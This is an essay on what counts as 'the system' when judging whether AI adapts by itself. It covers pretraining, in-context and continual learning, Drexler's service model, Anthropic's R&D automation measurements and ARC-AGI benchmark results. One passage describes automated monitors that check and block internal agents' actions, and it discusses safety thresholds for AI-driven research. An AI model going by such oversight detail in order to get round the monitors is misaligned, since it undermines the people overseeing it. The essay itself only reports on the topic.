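Suppose a wholesaler uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to copy invoices into its accounts. A new supplier quotes prices with tax included, which no other supplier does. Claude adds the tax a second time, and the accounting software rejects the entry because the totals don't match.

| What counts as the system | What happens next | Who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They stay exactly as they were | Nothing inside the system |
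| The weights and the context window | Claude reads the error message, works out the cause and enters the rest of the batch correctly | The system, until the session ends |
| The model and its harness | Claude saves a note about the supplier, and the harness loads it next time | The system, for as long as the note survives |
| The model and its training process | A later training run includes invoices of this kind, and Claude no longer needs the note | The system, though people started the run |
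| Anthropic as a whole | Engineers notice the failures, collect examples and release a better model | The system, which now includes the engineers |

If only the weights count as the system, a model with fixed weights never adapts to anything, no matter how many surprises it recovers from. That boundary is attractive because the developer built the weights and every customer gets the same ones, but it also excludes short-lived learning, which people readily credit in each other. For example, a hotel guest who learns the way to her room and forgets it a week later did adapt to the hotel.

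The context window is the text a model can take in at one time, including the prompt and the session so far. Kriuk objects to crediting the model with what it does there, because he counts writing prompts as human adaptation, so the human has been "moved, not removed". That objection is fair when a specialist spends a week perfecting a prompt, but less so in the invoice case, where the useful text was an error message that nobody wrote to help Claude. A context window can hold a person's advice, results from the world and the model's own notes, and only the advice is clearly adaptation by a person.

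Adding the harness also affects Kriuk's demand for systems that can change their own structure to suit a problem. He points out that a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with 70 billion parameters does not turn into a decision tree when a decision tree would work better. That is true, but if the harness lets the model write and run code, the model can build a decision tree in a few minutes and use that. Whether the system has changed its structure then depends on whether the new program is part of it.

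People also build harnesses, and scores on the interactive test ARC-AGI-3 show that a harness can help a great deal. A sensible way to divide the credit is to ask whether anyone changed the harness for the task at hand. An empty notebook provided for every task is general equipment, like a desk and a pencil. But a tool that an engineer wrote after seeing a new supplier's invoices is the engineer's adaptation, even if Claude calls it.

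At the fourth boundary, the system includes the procedure that turns data into weights. Chollet's formal scheme suggests this boundary, since he treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as its product. Even then, people outside the system run the procedure and choose its data. Kriuk distinguishes "automated" systems, in which one algorithm tunes another, from adaptive ones because people still have to tune the first algorithm.

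If a system is defined to include the whole company that develops it, almost no system is narrow. A 1980s tax program together with its programmers could handle any change in the tax law, and eventually chess. Defining the system as only its weights is equally unhelpful, because then nothing adapts. A useful boundary lies somewhere between these two, and a claim that a system adapts by itself means little unless its author specifies the boundary.

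### Pretraining and evolution

People are born with abilities that came from evolution, and nobody counts this against their capacity to adapt. The same reasoning applies to Claude, though a critic might say that it can read an unfamiliar invoice only because Anthropic had already trained it on an enormous amount of text. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, meaning that it is a practical way to reach a starting point from which other kinds of learning can work.

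Pretraining is comparable to evolution up to a point. Both happen before the learner faces any particular task, and both produce a learner that needs far less experience than one starting from nothing. A person can learn to recognise a new animal from one picture partly because evolution supplied a visual system that already divides scenes into objects. If that still counts as the person's own adaptation, a useful starting point shouldn't by itself disqualify a model's learning.

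However, the two processes leave very different things behind. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated how little the genome can specify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Naming the target of one connection among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections, and it cannot contain learned knowledge such as French or tax law.

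A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times the genome's capacity. It has room for French and tax law, and pretraining text contains both. The people who wrote that text had also already solved many of the tasks a user might set. Evolution gave humans no comparable set of worked answers to the problems of 2026.

Developers can also prepare a model for tests they know about, which is the main reason to consider its pretraining data when judging it. This reason doesn't apply to people, because evolution could not have prepared anyone for a driving test.

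Chollet describes two old views of the human mind. In one, the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms that evolution built. In the other, it is a blank slate that can turn any experience into skill. He thinks many researchers now imagine this blank slate as a randomly initialised network that gets all its abilities from training data. He considers both views probably wrong. If so, pretraining has no single human counterpart. It corresponds partly to evolution and partly to childhood and school, and the pretrained model resembles an educated adult more than a newborn.

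An educated adult can still meet a new problem, and so can a pretrained model. If generality is defined by who does the adapting, credit for solving the problem depends mainly on whether pretraining gave the model a general ability that it then applied or the solution itself.

### Acquiring a task from the prompt, or recognising it

A model given a few examples in its prompt may be learning a new task from them, or the examples may only indicate which task from its pretraining the user wants. The results look the same in both cases unless an experimenter designs a test where they would differ.

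*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) tested whether language models learn a task from the examples in their prompts. The researchers gave models examples of classification tasks, such as sentences labelled by sentiment, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy barely fell in any of the 12 models, though it should have fallen sharply if the models had been learning the task from the examples. The models apparently picked up the kind of question and the form of the answer from the examples, and could already do the rest.

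Later results complicate this. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels so that every positive example was labeled "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly kept answering as they had learned to in pretraining, while large models followed the swapped labels much more often. The large models could not have been relying only on the labels' usual meanings, which would have produced the opposite answers. Still, they only had to learn to swap two labels, and they could already tell praise from complaint.

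It helps to know everything a model was trained on when testing whether it can learn a task that was absent from training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2023) met this condition by training small transformers on artificial problems, where each task was a hidden set of numbers that turned inputs into outputs. With only a few training tasks, the model treated every new problem as one of those tasks, which is retrieval. Once the variety of training tasks passed a threshold, the model could solve problems from outside the training set almost as well as the best standard method for the whole family of tasks.

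That is good evidence that in-context learning can go beyond retrieval, and that the variety of the training material determines whether it does. But the researchers chose one mathematical type for all the problems, so new problems differed only in their numbers, which is a much smaller step than a new type of problem.

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is a more natural test because it has almost no presence on the web. Earlier researchers had put a Kalamang grammar book in a model's prompt and found that the model could then translate to some extent. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the parts of the book separately and found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated example sentences and little from the grammatical explanations. The models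 did acquire something they could not have retrieved, but they used the examples far better than the explanations, whereas a human linguist would want both.

De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, but finds that it has limited ability to generalize to unseen tasks. In a large set of tests that tried to separate out memorisation and the effects of wording, the models picked up regularities in the prompt and became less reliable when the test items differed from the examples.

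So the answer for the context-window boundary depends on the task. Claude's handling of the new supplier is probably mostly recognition, since tax-inclusive prices are common and pretraining text must discuss them often. A supplier who used an invented number system would give Claude more to learn, so a correct entry would be stronger evidence of adaptation.

### Learning that lasts after release

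Researchers use "continual learning" for learning that goes on after deployment and adds new skills without erasing old ones. Keeping the old skills is the hard part, because when a training procedure adjusts a network's weights to fit new material, it usually disturbs weights that older skills rely on. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and measured how much worse it became at answering general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after a popular lighter method, which trains a small set of added weights. Their own method stores facts in a large bank of memory slots and updates only the slots most specific to the new material. With this method, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11%. This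 is a big improvement for storing facts, but less is known about whether the method would work for skills.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a larger part in its own training. The model reads a passage and writes study notes, and a program then fine-tunes it on them. A reinforcement-learning loop rewards the model for notes that help it answer questions later without the passage in view. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the raw passage and 47.0% after training on its own notes. But as it trained on a series of passages, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse.

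Here the model wrote the material that changed its weights, while the researchers built the loop and decided what it should reward. If the system is defined as the weights alone, it did adapt this time, but it did not cause the change. A full account has to include the training program and the people who set it up once and then left it alone.

Saving notes through the harness avoids forgetting because it doesn't change the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would not count such notes as memory, and their unease is partly justified because some practical knowledge is hard to write down. Someone who has handled invoices for ten years can easily write a note about one supplier, but may be unable to put into a note their sense of which invoices look wrong.

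### The adapter missing from "foundation model"

Stanford University researchers introduced the term "foundation model", now widely used for models like Claude, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines it as a model trained on broad data that "can be adapted (e.g., fine-tuned) to a wide range of downstream tasks". The verb is passive, and the definition doesn't specify who does the adapting.

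In 2021 an engineer usually did the adapting. A company would fine-tune a pretrained model on labelled examples to get a system for one purpose, such as sorting complaints. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" because they regarded the model as incomplete in itself and as a common basis for many task-specific models. Later, users began doing much of the adapting through prompts, and now a model with a suitable harness can do some of it too. The definition covers all of these cases as written.

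This makes it useful for describing an industry where one model ends up in thousands of products. It also leaves lawmakers to decide which duties fall on a company that modifies somebody else's model. But it doesn't classify a model as narrow or general. Under a capability definition, handling a wide range of tasks counts towards generality, but by Goertzel's criterion, a model that engineers must rework for each task is the raw material for many narrow systems. Kriuk takes roughly this view when he says that scale has produced "broader narrow intelligence".

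Chollet takes a description of AI from a survey by Hernández-Orallo, who was paraphrasing McCarthy. It requires machines to do tasks they have never seen and "have not been prepared for beforehand". This description also leaves unclear whether pretraining on most of the public internet counts as preparation, and whether preparation has to be deliberate.

### Generality in the development process

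The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks generality can lie in the whole organization. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that can do everything. AI research and development consists of tasks such as gathering data, choosing designs, training and testing, and AI can take these over one at a time, as it does other tasks. Once it has taken over enough of them, a largely automated process can produce a new AI service for nearly any task someone wants done.

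Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Each service could be narrow, such as one that only translates documents or only designs circuits. The generality lies in the process that makes the services, and making new services is itself one of the services. He separates learning from doing, so a finished translator need not learn while it works. The process can also improve itself without any single system rewriting its own code. He calls this recursive technology improvement to distinguish it from recursive self-improvement.

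In the invoice example, Drexler's process would detect demand for handling tax-inclusive prices, then build, test and release a small program to do it. The program would be narrow by every definition so far, but the wholesaler would get what it needed each time. This differs from the 1980s tax program and its programmers only in how much of the work people do. If people do all of it, the process shows only that people are general. The process as a whole is a general AI system if they do almost none, even though no single model inside it is general.

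Gwern Branwen had already argued against the underlying idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expects systems that act for themselves to beat passive tools, because acting is worth more to customers and because a system that can choose its own data and computations learns better. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo took the ideas in Drexler's report seriously but was sceptical of many of its conclusions, including the claim that a collection of services would keep pace with a unified agent.

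Events since then favour the critics on one point. Companies trained a few very broad models and used them for translation, coding and accounting, rather than building thousands of separate narrow services, because what a model learns from one kind of text helps it with others. Drexler's claim about development has held up better, since AI is now taking over parts of AI research task by task, much as he described.

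### When AI adapts AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that humans drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history, and that the company now delegates a growing share of the work to AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a way to measure that share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The measure, a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop.

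Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels in between. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

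To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

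The size of the jump also depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If Claude was already doing most of the work on many tasks under close direction, slightly looser direction would move all of them to "leads" at about the same time. The 26% is also a share of the work, not of the resulting progress, and a hundred routine experiments may matter less than one decision about what to train next.

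At large scale, "supervises" can't mean that a person looks at each step. On Anthropic's busiest internal platform, about 30,000 agents (models running with tools on tasks of their own) were at work at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automatic system passed about 50 high-priority transcripts a week to people.

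An outside assessment followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the supporting figure that benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

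Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is only 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check the reasoning.

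Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That seems inconsistent with a doubling of the overall pace. Perhaps people overestimate how much AI helps them, or perhaps the parts of research that AI speeds up most don't limit the overall pace. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) had already warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

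Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people, and less from AI contributing on its own. This is METR's most relevant finding for a definition based on who does the adapting. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

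The boundary problem then appeared in Anthropic's documents. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two statements about it. On November 9, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10, it said in a stock-market filing that it had determined that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner says, both can be true, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

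METR disagreed with Anthropic about the timing. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic has since placed a small restriction on AI adapting AI. Its chief executive says that from November 30 the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety work, and much research could plausibly be classified either way.

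### Whether the contrast between people and system survives

By Goertzel's criterion, a system is narrow if it needs *human* reprogramming when its context changes. Suppose that an AI, with no person involved, writes the wholesaler a new invoice program each time a supplier does something unusual. The invoice program no longer counts as narrow, because no human reprograms it. But while the two systems together adapt to change, the program alone is no better at handling a new kind of invoice than it was when a person maintained it.

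Chollet's version fits this case better because it refers to developers, who don't have to be human. If Claude prepares the training data for its successor, Claude's knowledge of a task counts as preparation, just as an engineer's does. A test would be fair only if the task were new to both Claude and the engineers. That would be hard to establish, since Claude has read far more than any engineer.

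It also helps to divide adaptation into steps. Mint's account of AL5 lists them as identifying a problem, determining what work it needs, developing and testing a solution, and putting the solution into use. In the invoice example, the accounting software identified the problem and Claude did the rest. In the research that Claude "leads", people typically supply the high-level prompt and remain responsible for the outcome, while Claude does most of the work in between. A record of who took each step, with a statement of what counts as part of the system, distinguishes these cases even when the words "human" and "system" no longer do.

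People also choose the goals that the adaptation serves. Kriuk treats this as the last difference between his adaptive systems and general ones, which would form their own goals. Many people would be content with a system that handled every other step of adaptation and left the choice of goals to them, and under most definitions of general AI this would not count against it.

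## Test results on tasks neither the system nor its makers had seen

A test of adaptation has to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, which is the idea behind Chollet's developer-aware generalization. He published a first attempt at such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), alongside his 2019 paper. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, now runs the test and has released two harder versions. AI systems at first solved almost none of the tasks in each version, but the best now solve nearly all the tasks in all three. It is still disputed how much of that improvement is adaptation.

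### Puzzles on a grid

ARC-AGI-1, the original version, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row has a single grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with the next. Official scores come from puzzles that developers can't see.

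The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of operations its makers had written by hand. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although developers had greatly scaled up pretraining.

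Scores jumped when systems began doing more work on each puzzle after seeing it. In the 2024 competition, an entry reached 53.5% through test-time training, which briefly trains a model on the puzzle's own examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models instead reasoned at length before answering. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats their results as the first sign of fluid intelligence in language models.

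ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. Many entrants used what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution to one puzzle, gets feedback and revises it. By November 2026, leading models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and up to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

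ARC Prize questions what those scores show. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data. It also believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so much of the range of possible puzzles that the models had little adapting left to do. A model can generate puzzles, solve them, have a program check the answers, and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over.

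The colour code is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge raised the score, since any model trained on the web would have seen the public puzzles. But developers had a reason to prepare for the test. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores in their model documentation that year. Once developers can generate unlimited practice puzzles, a hidden puzzle is much like a new level of CoinRun, which Chollet considered a new example of a familiar task.

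### Reusing an inferred rule

A person who has worked out the rule about grey cells can do more with it than fill in the next grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can do the same. (Melanie Mitchell also sits on the academic panel that reviews ARC Prize's methods.) They gave models the usual examples and then set five further tasks:

- write the rule as a computer program
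- sort five new pairs of grids into those that follow the rule and those that don't
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five further tasks on 21% to 58%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

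Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. No formal study has tested people on the new puzzles, so nobody knows how often a person would pass all five tasks. Beger and colleagues also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to save money.

It is also unclear whether the models failed to reuse a rule or failed to find it. Each task began in a fresh session, so the model had to infer the rule again from the examples. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles in both. Beger and colleagues tested this on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tasks once each, and in 20.2% when given one kind of task five times. Most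 of the unreliability therefore appears even when the kind of task stays the same. Without the task of making up a new pair, the two rates are nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

Beger and colleagues put more weight on cases where a model contradicted its own program. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the program's output matched the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. But a correct program's output will nearly always differ from a wrong answer, so the low figure mostly reflects how they selected the cases. The result does show that models made mistakes on puzzles for which they had written a working program. However, these models had to start over, whereas a person who had written down the right rule could look at it again. The study is strong evidence that one correct grid doesn't show a dependable grasp of the rule, and weaker evidence that models can't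 reuse a rule they still have in front of them.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. It resembles the version of the seven-by-seven board game in which the model learned only by playing. ARC Prize tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning.

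On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

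The foundation set up its own studio to make the games and tested whether any two were too alike. If one program could solve both games and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably weren't distinct enough. Each level also had to be hard enough that a player choosing moves at random would win less than once in 10,000 attempts, although the designers accepted some luck on the tutorial levels. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are "semi-private" because ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models, which requires sending them through other companies' servers. It keeps the other half for its competition.

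To calibrate the games, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco and had ten people try each candidate game. It kept a game only if at least two of them independently finished every level the first time they saw it. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

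### How the score works

ARC Prize scores each level by the number of actions the player takes, compared with a human baseline. Reasoning between moves doesn't count. The formula is:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took, and *h* is the median number among the people who completed the level. With an even number of people, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. Because of the square, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The paper gives 115% as the highest level score, although the formula as printed squares the limit and allows 132%.

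Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an AI agent takes 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first three levels and then fails:

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
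| 4 | Fails | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 1.6875 |

The agent's score for the game is 1.6875/15, or 11.25%. A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%, so the limit doesn't change this score. The final score is the average over all the games. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

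This is a rough version of Chollet's learning measure that uses actions in place of experience and doesn't require computing the length of a shortest program. The designers deal with priors by building the games only on core knowledge, and with generalization difficulty by making the games differ from one another.

Agents with similar scores may have learned different amounts of a game. An agent that finished every level in twice as many actions as people needed would score 25%. One that matched people on the first two levels and then got stuck would score 20%, despite having learned only the beginning of the game.

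### Skill supplied by the designer

Before the full release, ARC Prize held a month-long contest in the summer of 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on the hidden games with a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71%. It built a graph of the screens it had seen and the actions that connected them, then searched the graph for actions that would make progress. Neither system was a language model.

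Neither the agents nor their developers had seen the hidden games, so in that sense the agents passed a developer-aware test. But the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes both agents as exploring as many actions as possible, hoping to find a winning combination by chance. Blind Squirrel's designer decided that it would draw a map before the agent saw any game, whereas a person might decide to draw one after getting lost in a maze. An agent can therefore do well on games its designer has never seen partly because the designer knows what kind of games they will be.

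ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for language models. The researchers worked with three public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't had access to. Duke University's harness let the model write and run Python code to search and reorganise its record of past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

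ARC Prize drew two conclusions. The model could win TR87 through the same interface, so its earlier failure wasn't due to an inability to read the screen. The harness didn't help on BP35, so success on games the researchers had seen didn't carry over to games they hadn't. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is harder to accept as stated because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers worked with. The harness worked extremely well on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another, so it was unreliable but clearly more than a solution to three known games.

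The ARC Prize Foundation decided to measure official scores without a harness, arguing that a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". It also refused to report scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying people's moves. A language model can't play without some harness, so in practice the foundation used a minimal one that was the same for every model.

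### From half a percent to nearly everything

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly.

| 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | None, in ARC Prize's terms |
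| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not labelled |

ARC Prize changed the test conditions slightly just before Claude Opus 4.8 took the record with 1.5%. Its rewritten prompt invited models to carry notes from one turn to the next, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt may explain some of the rise from 0.50% to 1.5%, but it can hardly explain the jump to 30%.

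ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which testers hadn't seen a model do before.

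OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand for the state of the game, the controls and its plans. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says this surprised the foundation, which had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when the models won. Instead, once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

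This efficiency applies only to actions. Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. ARC Prize paid human testers, who had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A system that deliberates for a very long time but learns from few moves does well on this measure. That is appropriate if mistakes have serious consequences, but the system might do badly in a job that needs quick answers.

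By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't label the harness, but its score of 99.95% for GPT-6 is in line with Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100% probably come from that kind of harness too.

The same list includes models that solve the grid puzzles but can hardly play the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. Such a profile would be surprising in a person. One explanation is that these models had been trained heavily on the puzzle format and can't adapt to much else. Another is that a puzzle fits into one prompt, while a game goes on for many turns and requires the player to remember what happened, so the way a harness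 handles memory becomes very important.

### Whether memory belongs to the system

Five days after the Opus 5 result, OpenAI argued that the test had been unfair to its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two faults in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long.

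OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Opus 5's 30.16%, which some coverage compared with the 38.3%, came from the hidden games. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average person is a better comparison because it also covers the public games.

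Chollet accepted much of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed.

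At its lowest reasoning setting above none, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning off, it scored 35.2% with the harness and 96.7% with the adapter. There can't have been much private reasoning to preserve then, so most of the adapter's gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. Oddly, Astra's score with the Standard harness was higher with reasoning off than at the low setting.

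TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% to announce that the age of AGI had begun. The article objects to the widely repeated comparison between that figure and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming the model was AGI, and Knoop said there wasn't yet enough evidence to claim that.

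TNW also argues that the 99.9% result belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This matters when comparing models, but it isn't a strong objection to counting the result as the system's own adaptation. Nobody wrote the memory features specifically for these games, and any developer who uses OpenAI's interface can use them, so they are like the empty notebook in the invoice example. The people who took the test could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and they would probably have done poorly too if they had lost those thoughts and had only brief notes to go by.

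ARC Prize reasonably answers that a future AGI should be able to win with the Standard harness, since it supplies all the information needed. A very capable system ought to write itself good notes, but a system that fails to do so may have trouble taking notes under unfamiliar conditions and still be good at learning games. The Provider Adapter result is better evidence of whether the system people use can adapt, while the Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies.

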